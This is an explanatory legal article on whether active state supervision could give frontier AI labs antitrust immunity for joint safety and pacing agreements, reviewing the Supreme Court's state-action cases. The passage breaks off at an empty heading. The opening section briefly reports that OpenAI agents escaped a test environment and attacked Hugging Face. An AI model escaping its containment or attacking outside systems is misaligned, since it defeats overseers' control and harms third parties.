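# Active state supervision of AI companies' joint safety agreements under US antitrust law

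## Why joint safety agreements raise an antitrust problem, and what state-action immunity offers

Under the US doctrine of state-action immunity, federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints on competition that are a state's own policy. Private companies are also immune if the state has clearly chosen to displace competition in their field and state officials actively supervise what the companies do. Courts developed the doctrine in disputes about raisins, liquor prices, title insurance and dentistry, and it may now also apply to artificial intelligence. The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (the frontier labs) are discussing agreements with one another to test, delay or limit those models for safety, and competitors who make such agreements may break federal law.

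A joint safety agreement is an agreement between competing labs, made for safety, on testing, sharing risk information, release conditions or the pace of development. One that slows or limits development or release is a pacing agreement, and pacing agreements pose most of the legal risk.

### What the labs want to coordinate

Pacing agreements became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He gave two reasons: AI systems have begun to help build their own successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

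His plan has three steps. First, each lab gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work. A lab can do this alone, and Anthropic committed to it immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries coordinate on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, coordination extends to other governments, including authoritarian ones.

The second step raises antitrust questions. Holland & Knight, a law firm that analysed the essay, says the labs might agree on capability checkpoints (a model that shows some dangerous ability must pass stated safety checks before further development or release), the amount of computing power used in training, the structure of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". In a footnote, he specified government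 mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should voluntarily set standards together while legislation takes its course.

Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the general idea but was less worried about the law. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. Both men can be right, because whether the labs need an exemption depends heavily on what they agree to do.

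### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would outlaw most commercial agreements, so the Supreme Court has long held that it covers only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Under the per se rule, courts condemn certain kinds of agreement without asking whether the particular agreement caused harm or had a good justification. The standard examples are fixing prices, dividing up markets and restricting output. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained that courts ordinarily condemn price fixing and output limits this way "because the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high".

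Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing their harms to competition against their benefits to it. The plaintiff must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition in some market. The defendant then offers a procompetitive justification, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved the same benefit. The Supreme Court applied the rule of reason in *NCAA*, even though the case involved a limit on output, because a sports league cannot exist unless its teams agree on some rules.

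Section 1 also requires an agreement, so it does not cover a lab that decides on its own to stop work on a model because its managers fear it.

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists four kinds of plaintiff that can bring antitrust cases: the Department of Justice (the only one that can bring criminal cases), the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general acting for their residents, and private parties, who bring most antitrust suits. A private plaintiff who wins recovers treble damages (three times the loss) plus legal fees. Each member of an unlawful agreement can be liable for the whole sum, with no right to make the other members contribute. Even if a lab persuades the Justice Department not to sue, the Federal Trade Commission, states and private parties still can.

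### From sharing warnings to capping compute

Sharing information about risks is the least likely of the labs' joint measures to raise antitrust problems. In 2014 the two federal antitrust agencies issued a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, and warnings about a model's vulnerabilities look much the same. Problems arise when the shared material also reveals release dates, prices or product plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate on pace, output, capabilities or release timing.

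OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own evaluations on each other's public models in 2025, and Felstead thinks such cross-testing is unlikely to raise serious antitrust concerns. The federal National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees rule-of-reason treatment to research joint ventures made by contract and to bodies that develop technical standards. Participants who notify the antitrust agencies are also liable only for actual damages, rather than treble damages. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or provision of a member's products, so it largely doesn't cover pacing agreements.

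When labs agree on shared release conditions, they start to limit what customers can buy. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* gives a realistic example. A recent executive order asks labs to let the government review new frontier models for 30 days before release. Suppose several labs would like to offer more time, but each fears falling behind competitors if it acts alone. They could agree on a longer period, but a court could treat that agreement as a restraint on output.

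Labs could also agree to evaluation-triggered pauses. If a test shows that one model has reached a set capability threshold, its developer, and perhaps other labs, must stop until certain conditions are met. These pauses have had the most careful legal treatment because a detailed proposal exists to analyse.

A shared cap on training compute is probably the hardest safety agreement to defend, although its legality would depend on details that nobody has written down yet. Compute is an input, and rivals who jointly limit an input also limit what they can make with it. A flat cap also restricts every large training run, including runs that would have produced something harmless, whereas a test-based pause at least begins with evidence that some model is dangerous.

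### The coordinated pausing scheme

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett published the proposal in 2023 as *Coordinated pausing*. Felstead sets out its five steps:

1. Developers have their frontier models tested for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses further training, holds back that model and similar ones, and publishes no related research.
3. Other developers receive notice, and they also pause work on similar models.
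4. During the pause, researchers analyse the capability and put precautions in place.
5. Work resumes only once the models meet stated safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to put a pause into practice, and Felstead assesses the antitrust risk of each. If the labs pause voluntarily, under public pressure and with no commitment to each other, there is little risk because there is no agreement. A contract to pause carries considerable risk because the labs would be promising one another to curtail research, development and supply, which is an output restriction.

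A design with a shared auditor falls between these two. Each lab makes its own contract with the same outside auditor and promises to stop when the auditor reports a failure, whether the failing model is its own or a competitor's. Felstead sees a respectable argument for the rule of reason here, particularly if the tests are objective and leave the auditor no discretion. He doubts that this design removes the problem, because one firm's failed test still suppresses another firm's output. In the remaining design, the law requires the pause, and labs do not violate antitrust law by obeying it.

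Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, points out that a pause works only if the labs commit to it, notify each other, verify compliance and punish defection. A plaintiff would use those same features to prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. A lab's lawyers could lower the legal risk by making its promises vaguer, but the other labs would then have less reason to believe those promises.

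### Why safety is a weak defence

*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the main obstacle to defending a joint safety agreement on the ground that the labs' aim is to prevent disasters, not to raise prices. The society's ethical code forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would push engineers into cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, and a defendant cannot use the rule of reason to reopen that decision. The Court added that if some industry is an exception, its members should take the argument to Congress.

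This is uncomfortably close to the case for pacing. The labs complain that competition makes each of them move too fast, and the engineers made much the same complaint.

There are ways to distinguish the two. Felstead notes that the worst AI risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not parties to any transaction, so a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause with a test-based trigger. That may be right, but the argument does not fit the rule of reason very well. Under that rule, courts weigh effects on competition, and preventing harm to third parties, however great, is not obviously a benefit to competition.

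An Institute for Law & AI paper, *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, offers another argument, based on the somewhat more lenient treatment that the Court has sometimes given to professional ethics rules. A professional body of AI engineers might forbid its members to build unsafe systems. To qualify for the rule of reason, the ban would have to correct some market failure and avoid directly affecting price or output. The paper claims only that this argument is colourable, not that it would win. A fixed delay on releases would have difficulty meeting the output condition.

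Mondaq reports that Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, sees no need for an exemption because the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, has offered to meet with any lab that has a concrete concern. Risk-sharing and common tests probably don't need an exemption, but neither man, in the remarks Mondaq quotes, said that labs could lawfully agree to delay releases.

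The labs' lawyers have been cautious even about the milder agreements. Just Security quotes testimony from Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which several large labs share safety information. He said members took a conservative approach even to discussing how to identify distillation, the practice of training a new model on another company's outputs, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This evidence comes from people who want the law changed. Meserole speaks for the industry, and the article is by people who helped shape the pending Schiff-Banks bill, which would protect some coordinated delays. The article also concedes that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may limit cooperation. Still, the risk of treble damages can keep a company out of an agreement even if it doesn't expect to lose in court.

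### What a state could offer

The Court told the engineers to take their argument to Congress. State-action immunity, which comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), lets a state legislature make the same kind of judgment. In that case, a California statute allowed farmers to propose a marketing programme for their crop. To hold up the price of raisins, the raisin programme let growers sell only 30 per cent of their standard raisins through ordinary channels and put the rest into pools that a committee controlled. Most of the crop left the state, so buyers across the country bore the cost.

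The Court assumed that the programme would have violated the Sherman Act if private growers had set it up by contract among themselves, but upheld it. California had adopted the programme through a state commission, after a public hearing, and enforced it with penalties, and the Court found no sign that Congress had meant the Act to restrain a state in carrying out its own policy. The Court added that a state cannot confer immunity simply by authorising people to violate the Act or by declaring their conduct lawful.

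Because of that limit, private parties now have to meet two conditions, which lawyers call the *Midcal* test after a 1980 Supreme Court case about wine prices. The state must have clearly stated a policy of displacing competition in the field, and it must actively supervise the private conduct. Active supervision means that state officials have, and use, the power to review particular restraints and reject those that do not fit the policy. This second condition is the harder one to meet, so from here on we assume that a state has met the first with a statute that plainly authorises joint safety agreements between frontier labs.

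State-action immunity would appeal strongly to the labs because it defeats a federal antitrust claim no matter who brings it, whereas guidance from the Justice Department would not stop a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing. The labs also would not have to persuade a court that safety is good for competition. Unlike the legally required pause that Alaga and Schuett propose, in which the government writes the rule, this approach could let the labs write their own agreement, but the state agency supervising it would have to adopt it as the state's own.

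No state appears to have enacted a scheme for supervising agreements between labs, though this conclusion rests on the lack of any such scheme in the legal commentary, not on a search of all fifty state codes. California's SB 53, a leading state law on frontier AI, requires each large developer to publish and follow its own safety framework but creates no process for approving agreements between developers. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that a federal AI law should primarily be a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

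As an example of what a state might supervise, suppose four competing frontier labs sign a contract. It sets a capability threshold, defined as a score on a test of how well a model can carry out cyber-attacks. When any lab's model reaches that score, the lab withholds it from release for 90 days, and the other three hold back similar models during that period.

Under Felstead's grading, this is a pausing agreement, which carries considerable risk. The promise by the other three labs is the riskier part, because it blocks the release of models that may never have reached the score. The four labs have also not settled who decides which models count as similar, or what happens on day 91 if nobody has fixed the problem.

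## What the Supreme Court has required of state supervisors

If a state agency approved the four labs' contract and someone sued over it, a federal court would have to decide whether the agency had really supervised the labs. The Supreme Court has never said in general terms how much supervision is enough. In four cases between 1980 and 1992, involving liquor prices, hospital privileges and insurance rates, it found each time that the state had done too little. So most of what lawyers know about active supervision comes from what officials failed to do in those cases.

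### Wine prices in California

The two-part test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980), which concerned a California law that let the wine trade fix its own prices and then made them binding. A producer could sign a "fair trade" contract fixing the price at which wholesalers resold its wine to shops, and had to file that contract with the state. If a brand had no such contract, wholesalers had to post a price schedule for it. California had three trading areas, and one wholesaler's posted price bound all the others in the same area. Anyone who sold to a shop for less risked a fine or the loss of their licence.

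In July 1978 the state's alcohol regulator charged Midcal, a distributor in southern California, with selling 27 cases of wine below the prices in the Gallo winery's schedule. Midcal admitted the charge but asked a California court to stop the state from enforcing the entire pricing system, arguing that it violated the Sherman Act, and the court ruled for Midcal. California's supreme court had recently struck down the matching rules for spirits, in a case with evidence that five leading brands of gin sold at the same price of $4.89 a bottle. An association of liquor retailers appealed the Midcal ruling because the regulator did not.

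The US Supreme Court sided with Midcal. When a producer dictates wholesalers' prices, it ends price competition among them as effectively as if they had agreed the prices themselves, so the system broke federal law unless state-action immunity protected it. California met the first condition for immunity because its legislature had stated its policy plainly, but it failed the second, active supervision. The state only authorised private companies to set prices and punished sellers who departed from them. It did not set prices itself, check whether they were reasonable, regulate the terms of the fair trade contracts, monitor the market or re-examine the programme. The Court called this a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over what was essentially private price fixing.

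California regulated the wine trade through a statute, a filing system and penalties, but all of these served to enforce privately set prices. Price-fixing agreements often collapse because members cheat, and California was preventing the cheating for free. State enforcement without state review therefore harms competition more than a private agreement alone would.

The Court contrasted California's wine law with schemes that had earned immunity, such as the raisin programme. Under another immune California scheme, the state held a hearing whenever an existing car dealer objected to a new competitor nearby. Arizona's restrictions on advertising by lawyers were immune partly because the state's supreme court re-examined them when it enforced them. Detroit Edison, a Michigan utility whose regulator had passively accepted the rates and terms it filed, was not immune. A state that took over liquor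 distribution completely, as Virginia had, would be immune because it would have replaced private business decisions with its own.

The list of things California failed to do can't quite serve as a checklist, because a state that set wine prices itself would have no private price schedules to review. The Court did not say which items on the list would have saved the scheme, or how many.

### Liquor markups in New York

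New York also lost at the U.S. Supreme Court, in *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987), although its officials were somewhat more involved in liquor pricing than California's. New York law required a shop to charge at least 112 per cent of the wholesaler's posted price for a single bottle. But shops generally bought liquor by the case, and wholesalers could cut the case price without changing the bottle price.

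Suppose a wholesaler posts a price of $10 a bottle but sells a case of twelve for $96. The shop pays $8 a bottle and can't legally sell one for less than $11.20, which guarantees it a 40 per cent markup. Wholesalers advertised such guaranteed markups in trade publications, sometimes promising more than 30 per cent. The shop that brought the lawsuit had sold two bottles to state investigators at 18 per cent above its actual cost. The state suspended its licence for ten days and took a $1,000 bond.

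A judge on New York's highest court thought the state supervised the system, under which wholesalers chose the prices. The judge noted that the State Liquor Authority could let individual sellers depart from the rules for good cause, that it had issued its bulletin on case discounts in response to market conditions, and that the legislature often considered changing the law. The Supreme Court disagreed in a footnote, saying that neither the Authority's monitoring nor the legislature's re-examinations exerted "any significant control over retail liquor prices or markups".

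Another footnote is more favorable to states. The Court said that a simple law requiring shops to charge 12 per cent more than they had actually paid might satisfy the supervision requirement, though it did not decide the question. Such a law might suffice even though no official reviews anything, probably because the legislature has already chosen the formula and wholesalers cannot use it to dictate the shop's margin. New York's law used a similar formula but let private parties set the most important number in it.

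### Peer review of a surgeon in Oregon

The next case concerned doctors' treatment of a competitor rather than prices. Timothy Patrick was a surgeon in Astoria, Oregon, a city of about 10,000 people with one hospital. Most of the hospital's medical staff were employees or partners of a private group practice, the Astoria Clinic. Patrick joined the clinic as an employee in 1972, turned down a partnership a year later and opened a competing practice. The clinic's doctors then largely stopped working with him. They referred surgical patients to doctors as far as 50 miles away rather than to him. The clinic's surgeons also refused to provide backup cover for his patients, while colleagues criticised him for not having enough.

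In 1979 a clinic partner complained about one of Patrick's cases, and the hospital's medical staff committee passed the complaint to the state Board of Medical Examiners. Another clinic partner chaired the board committee that investigated the complaint, and he drafted the board's letter of reprimand. The board withdrew the letter after Patrick challenged it in court.

Two years later a clinic surgeon asked the hospital to review Patrick's privileges, his permission to treat patients there. In this process, called peer review, doctors judge a colleague's competence. The hospital's committee voted to recommend ending his privileges. He demanded a hearing, and the partner who had made the first complaint chaired it. The panel's members refused to testify about whether they were biased against him. Patrick resigned before they reached a decision. He sued the clinic's partners, and a jury awarded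 him $650,000, which the trial court tripled.

A federal appeals court found substantial evidence that the clinic's doctors had acted in bad faith, and called their conduct "shabby, unprincipled and unprofessional". It still threw out the award, because it held that Oregon had a policy in favour of peer review and actively supervised it. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988).

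The Court reasoned that when private parties restrain competition, there is a real danger that they are pursuing their own interests and not the state's, so the state must keep ultimate control over the restraint. The usual definition of active supervision comes from this opinion, which requires officials to "have and exercise power" over each private restraint, including the power to reject it. An unused power is therefore not enough, and neither is approval of a general system. Oregon could support peer review in general without having decided whether Astoria's hospital should exclude this surgeon.

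The clinic's doctors said that three separate parts of the state government supervised them. The Court took each in turn.

The first was Oregon's Health Division, which licensed hospitals. State law required every hospital to set up peer review procedures and to review them regularly, and the division could sue a hospital that had none or take away its licence. But the division could not overturn a decision to end a doctor's privileges, which was the decision that harmed competition. It could make a hospital adopt procedures, but the statute did not let it judge their quality.

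Hospitals had to notify the Board of Medical Examiners promptly when they ended or restricted a doctor's privileges. The notice was apparently meant to let the board consider action of its own, such as revoking the doctor's licence. Oregon law gave the board no power to reverse the hospital's decision, and the clinic's doctors could not show that it had ever reviewed privilege decisions or claimed the authority to reverse one.

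Finally, the Court considered whether Oregon's courts supervised these decisions. Oregon had no statute that provided for judicial review of them, and in the two cases the doctors cited, the Oregon Supreme Court had only assumed that review was available. Even if it was, the Oregon court had said that judges should check only that the hospital had followed a reasonable procedure and that there was some evidence of a threat to patients, without deciding whether the dismissal was right. The US Supreme Court held that such a limited review could not turn a private decision into the state's. It left open whether a state's courts could ever be the active supervisor, for instance by reviewing the merits of each decision.

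The doctors also argued that good medical care depends on peer review, and that the threat of antitrust liability would scare doctors away from it. The Court told them to take that argument to the legislature, as it had told the engineers ten years earlier. Congress had already protected some peer review in 1986, but too late to apply to this case. A worthy purpose did not reduce how much supervision the doctors needed, and it would not for labs that agreed to pause for safety.

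### Insurance rates that took effect by default

Oregon's officials lacked the power to overturn private decisions. In the title insurance case, officials had the power and hardly used it.

Title insurance protects a property buyer or lender against defects in the seller's ownership, such as a forged document or a missing heir. Before issuing a policy, the insurer searches the public records and examines what it finds, which is a major part of the service. In a number of states, insurers set a joint price for this work through rating bureaus, private bodies that the state licensed. Each bureau set uniform rates even though its members' costs and efficiency differed. In 1985 the Federal Trade Commission charged six of the largest title insurers with price fixing. One settled, leaving five that together accounted for 57 per cent of the industry's revenue.

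Wisconsin, Montana, Arizona and Connecticut remained in dispute when *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992) reached the U.S. Supreme Court. All four used a "negative option" system, in which a rating bureau filed its rates with the state insurance office and the rates took effect unless the office rejected them within a set time, such as 30 days. The Commission conceded that each state had a clear policy of allowing joint rates, so the parties disagreed only about supervision.

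Wisconsin's law looked strong on paper. The insurance commissioner had to examine the rating bureau at regular intervals and could reject rates after a hearing. Neither ever happened. The bureau made three major filings:

- In 1971 the commissioner asked for evidence to justify the new rates but approved them without it. The evidence arrived in 1978.
- In 1981 the bureau asked for an 11 per cent increase. Officials checked that the supporting data were accurate and approved it. Nobody looked into the insurers' expenses, although an official later testified that a substantive review was impossible without doing so.
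- In 1982 officials gave the filing a cursory reading and did not check the supporting material. The increase took effect because nobody objected.

Montana's bureau made only one major filing, in 1983. State officials met its representative and told him the rates could take effect at once, provided the bureau sent more data on profits. There was no evidence that it did.

Three tribunals had already reached different conclusions on this record. The Commission's administrative law judge found active supervision in Arizona and Montana but not in Wisconsin or Connecticut. The Commission found it in none of the four states. The Third Circuit appeals court then found it in all four, using a test borrowed from another appeals court. A state programme passed that test if it was in place with staff and funding, gave officials the power and duty to regulate under stated standards, was enforceable in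 the state's courts, and showed "some basic level of activity" to make private parties follow state policy.

The Supreme Court rejected that test as insufficient by six votes to three. A court may begin by asking whether officials had staff, money and legal power, but it must also ask how they used them. The Court held that the "mere potential for state supervision" cannot replace an actual decision by the state. In Wisconsin and Montana, officials had at most checked the filings' arithmetic, and they had not checked some filings at all. The insurers argued that under state law the regulators' silence counted as approval of the rates, but the Court held that, given these findings, the silence could not be treated as a real decision.

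The Court did not ban the negative option. In the earlier case *Southern Motor Carriers* (1985), trucking rates could also take effect without further state action, and the defendants kept their immunity. But there the government had conceded that the states actively supervised the rates, and a trial court had found that the state consistently held hearings on them. A state can presumably let a filing take effect after 30 days if it can show that officials examined it during that time, but it can't rely on the deadline as proof that they did.

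#### Who has to prove it, and what they have to prove

The party claiming the immunity bears the burden of proof. If private parties initially set rates and the state can only veto them, the defendants must show that officials took "the necessary steps to determine the specifics" of the scheme. This is awkward for a company to prove because the evidence is what the officials did, including which figures they read, what questions they asked and whether they waited for the answers. The dissenters thought it unfair to make a company's liability depend on how diligently its regulator had worked.

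The word "determine" in that phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that officials must set the scheme's terms themselves, or that they must find out what the terms are and judge them. The second reading fits the rest of the opinion better, because the Court expressly declined to question schemes in which regulators use sampling or a specified rate of return to supervise an industry "without complete control". It also declined to question schemes with an infrequent lapse in supervision.

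The Court said the purpose of the inquiry is to decide "whether the anticompetitive scheme is the State's own", not whether state regulation meets some standard "such as efficiency". It compared this to a question about causation, asking whether officials exercised enough independent judgment and control that the details of the rates came from deliberate state intervention and not simply from an agreement among private companies. On this approach, immunity would depend on whether officials had examined a rate increase and chosen to allow it, not on whether the increase was sensible. The dissenters doubted that a court could decide whether regulators had been active enough without also judging how well they regulated.

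Wisconsin and Montana did not want the immunity that the insurers claimed under the two states' laws. Together with 34 other states, they asked the Court for a stricter test and argued that broad immunity would hurt them. The Court agreed that it would. States regulate many industries without meaning to suspend competition in them. If any functioning regulatory programme conferred immunity, a state that set up a rating office could authorise price fixing by accident, and its officials would take the blame for prices they had never chosen. California, however, led a brief supporting the insurers.

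The decision is limited in two ways. The Court said that it should be read in light of "the gravity of the antitrust offense", and that no offence is more pernicious than price fixing. This leaves some room to argue that a milder restraint needs less supervision, but a pacing agreement resembles a joint limit on output, which is usually a per se offence too. The Court also did not decide whether state-action immunity applies when the Federal Trade Commission sues under its own statute rather than the Sherman Act. The Commission had previously claimed that the immunity does not apply, but it did not argue this here.

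By then the rating bureaus no longer existed. The insurers had abandoned them between 1981 and 1985 because private plaintiffs had filed so many treble-damages suits.

### Arizona and Connecticut

The Supreme Court sent the part of the case about the other two states back to the Third Circuit, which had earlier ruled for the insurers. In *Ticor Title Insurance v. Federal Trade Commission* (1993), the Third Circuit ruled against the insurers on both states. It read the Supreme Court's decision to mean that "a state's rubber stamp is not enough" and that officials must independently review and approve what private parties propose.

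Arizona was a fairly easy case. The insurance director could audit the rating bureau, hold public hearings, order it to stop a practice and revoke its licence. State law also required an examination at least every five years, but the department did none between 1968 and 1981. It never held a hearing on the bureau's rates or disapproved a filing. In 1968 it asked how the bureau had worked out part of a general rate filing, but there was no convincing evidence that the bureau justified the increase or that the state reviewed it. In 1980 the department announced a comprehensive investigation, which apparently never took place.

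Under Arizona law, rates took effect if the director did nothing for 15 days. In practice, the court noted in a footnote, the bureau waited until the director had stamped its filings "approved". The scheme still failed, despite the director's explicit approval of each filing, because nobody could show that any analysis had preceded that approval.

Connecticut came closer to passing. The state deliberately left title insurance rates to the market as far as it could. In the first of the bureau's two major filings, in 1966, the insurance department asked the bureau to justify a rate increase and later approved it, though there was no evidence that the bureau had given a satisfactory justification. In the second, in 1981, the bureau requested a 20 per cent increase. A state official testified that he had reviewed the request carefully and discussed its components with the bureau. He thought some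 of the insurers' expenses were quite high, but he had no authority to question them.

This is probably the most instructive failure, because the official seems to have done his job and supervision still failed for lack of authority and data. He read the filing, understood it and spotted what looked like a problem, but he could do nothing about expenses, which were a critical part of the rate. The Commission also found that the department had a "dearth of information" and never obtained what it needed to evaluate the rates.

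The Third Circuit called Connecticut "a closer question". The court had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them, and it held only that substantial evidence did. Another tribunal might have been free to find that Connecticut's careful 1981 review was good enough. The case therefore shows that supervision of this quality can be found inadequate, but not that it always must be.

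### The four constant requirements

The Court drew these rulings together in the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). The defendant was a state licensing board on which six of the eight members had to be practising dentists, and it had sent letters ordering non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. The Court held that a board with so many market participants in control needs active supervision just as a private company does. It called the supervision inquiry flexible, but it also identified a few requirements that apply in every case. Mintz's *No Active State Supervision, No Antitrust Immunity* (2015), a law firm's summary, lists four:

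1. The supervisor must review the substance of the anticompetitive decision, and not merely the procedures that produced it.
2. The supervisor must have the power to veto or modify particular decisions so that they accord with state policy.
3. The mere potential for supervision cannot replace an actual decision by the state.
4. The supervisor may not itself be an active market participant, meaning a person or firm that competes in the market it regulates.

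The first two requirements restate what the Court had said about Oregon's Health Division and medical board, and the third repeats *Ticor* almost word for word. The fourth goes further than the earlier cases, but the Oregon case shows why the Court might want it. A clinic partner there drafted the medical board's reprimand of his own competitor.

A scheme loses its immunity if the state fails any of these four requirements, but the Supreme Court has never ruled that meeting all four is enough. As Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Requires "Active State Supervision" over State Regulatory Agency* (2015) points out, the dental board never claimed that anyone had supervised its letters, so the Court did not have to decide what kind of supervision would have been sufficient.

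| Rule | Case | Failing fact |
|---|---|---|
| The state must do more than enforce private choices | *Midcal* | California punished wine discounts but neither set nor reviewed the prices |
| Monitoring a market is not control over it | *324 Liquor* | New York let wholesalers decide the shops' markups |
| Review must reach the substance of the decision | *Patrick* | The Health Division could act only on a hospital's procedures |
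| The supervisor must be able to overturn particular decisions | *Patrick* | The medical board received notice of lost privileges but could not restore them |
| Officials must actually use their power | *Ticor* | Wisconsin approved rates in 1971 and received the justification in 1978 |
| Approval must rest on a real evaluation | *Ticor* on remand | Arizona stamped filings without substantive review, and Connecticut's official could not question expenses |
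| The supervisor must not compete in the market | *North Carolina Dental* | Dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and the board claimed no outside supervisor |

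## The demanding view: a full review on the merits

The Supreme Court's cases contain few models of proper state supervision. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which brought the title insurance and dental cases, has given the most demanding account of what a state should do. It says officials must gather the facts about a private restraint, judge the restraint against standards set by the legislature, and normally explain their decision in writing.

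### The 2003 task force

FTC staff developed this reading because they thought courts were barely enforcing the supervision requirement. In 2001 the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, set up a staff task force on state-action immunity, which reported in September 2003. *The State Action Doctrine* (Ohlhausen 2005) summarised its findings for a federal commission reviewing the antitrust laws. The Supreme Court had said that states must engage in "pointed re-examination" and exercise "independent judgment and control", but nobody had explained what procedures this required. As a result the requirement had little effect, and the task force recommended clearer and stricter standards.

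According to the FTC's announcement of the report, the task force also objected that some courts ignored the costs that one state's regulation can impose on people elsewhere. This would be a serious objection to the four labs' contract, because if California approved it, customers in every other state would also wait 90 days for the model without having had a vote on the policy. But the task force only recommended that courts consider such costs, and similar costs had not stopped the Supreme Court from upholding the raisin programme.

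The commissioners voted 5-0 to release the report, but it was a staff document with no legal force. The FTC had more influence through a series of cases about moving companies.

### The household movers

Between 2003 and 2005 the FTC pursued associations of household movers in Indiana, Iowa, Minnesota, Alabama, Mississippi and Kentucky. It accused them of fixing prices by filing joint rates with state regulators. All but Kentucky's association settled.

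Indiana's settlement barred an association of about 70 movers from filing joint rates. The association could ask the FTC to lift the ban if it could show that state-action immunity covered its conduct, so the agency explained what it would look for. The FTC's *Indiana Household Movers and Warehousemen, Inc.; Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (2003) names three elements of active supervision:

1. An adequate factual record, which officials compile after giving notice and an opportunity to be heard.
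2. A written decision on the merits.
3. A specific assessment, both qualitative and quantitative, of how the private conduct measures up to the legislature's standards.

How much officials must find out depends on what the legislature has asked them to achieve. They should be able to show whether they checked the companies' figures independently and whether any samples they used were representative. They should also review long-lasting restraints periodically, using current data.

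The FTC said a written decision is not essential but is normally the clearest sign that officials assessed the conduct and took responsibility for it. A recording of their meeting might do instead if the public could follow the reasoning.

A state may pursue any goal it likes, even maximising an industry's profits, an example the FTC itself gave. But unless the state disavows consumer welfare as a goal, its officials must consider how the restraint will affect consumers and, as far as practicable, quantify the effect. This could surprise a legislature, because the agency would apparently have to make that assessment even under an AI statute that mentioned only catastrophic risk.

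The FTC justified this by appealing to political accountability. Voters who dislike a restraint's effects should be able to tell which officials allowed it. When an agency lets a joint filing through without comment, the movers and the agency can each blame the other.

Iowa's legislature gave its regulators wider power to review movers' rates in March 2003, while the FTC's case was under way. The FTC replied in a Federal Register notice (2003) that changing the statute was not enough without actual supervision. A state that passed a law on joint safety agreements would likewise have to show that its agency was using the new powers.

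### What Kentucky's regulator did

Kentucky's association had about 93 members. To raise rates, its members or board voted on an increase, and the association filed the new rates with the Kentucky Transportation Cabinet, a state agency. Once the rates took effect, every mover they covered had to charge them without discounts. The association conceded that this was price fixing unless it had immunity. The FTC conceded that Kentucky had a clear policy of allowing joint rates, so the two sides disagreed only about supervision.

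Majoras (2005) wrote for a unanimous FTC in *In the Matter of Kentucky Household Goods Carriers Association, Inc* that Kentucky had fallen far short of active supervision, even though it had reasonable written rules and had once followed some of them.

| | What Kentucky had | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A statute requiring procedures to ascertain movers' revenues and costs; annual financial reports in the 1970s and 1980s | Cost or revenue data to support the joint filings |
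| Method | A rule that rates must be "just and reasonable"; cost studies in the 1970s | Any formula or standard for judging an increase |
| Staff | One employee who reviewed rates | Evidence either way on whether one was enough |
| Public notice | A regulation requiring a newspaper notice of each increase | Any evidence of such a notice |
| Hearings | Power to hold them, and a duty to do so if someone protested | Any hearing on the joint rates since about 1960 |
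| Written decisions | A stamp on the filing | Written reasons for any increase |

The employee, William Debord, told the FTC's lawyers that he relied on his experience, conversations with truckers and publications such as the *Wall Street Journal*. He saw no need for an in-depth study because "common sense provided me that judgment". From 1992 to 2002 the association proposed nine general rate increases. The eight that Majoras listed would together have raised a rate by about 68 per cent. Debord could recall only one proposed increase that the agency had rejected.

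Some of the reasons Debord accepted were very weak. In December 1999 the association asked for a 10 per cent increase because rates for moves between states had risen by 5 per cent. A year later it asked for another 8 per cent for the same reason. Debord did not know how the private body set the interstate rates, and he acknowledged that movers routinely gave discounts on them, while Kentucky did not allow discounts.

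The association argued that hearings were unnecessary because Debord told it in advance which proposals he would accept. The FTC replied that he had never obtained the information he needed to judge them. The four labs would probably also talk to agency staff before filing their contract, but under this ruling those talks would do little to show active supervision unless the staff already had the evidence needed to judge the contract.

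Kentucky's Transportation Cabinet declared that it actively supervised the movers. The FTC gave this no weight, because whether a state supervises is a question of fact, which an agency's own assessment of its work does not settle. The state's attorney general said in a brief that a ruling against the association was consistent with state policy.

#### What would have been enough

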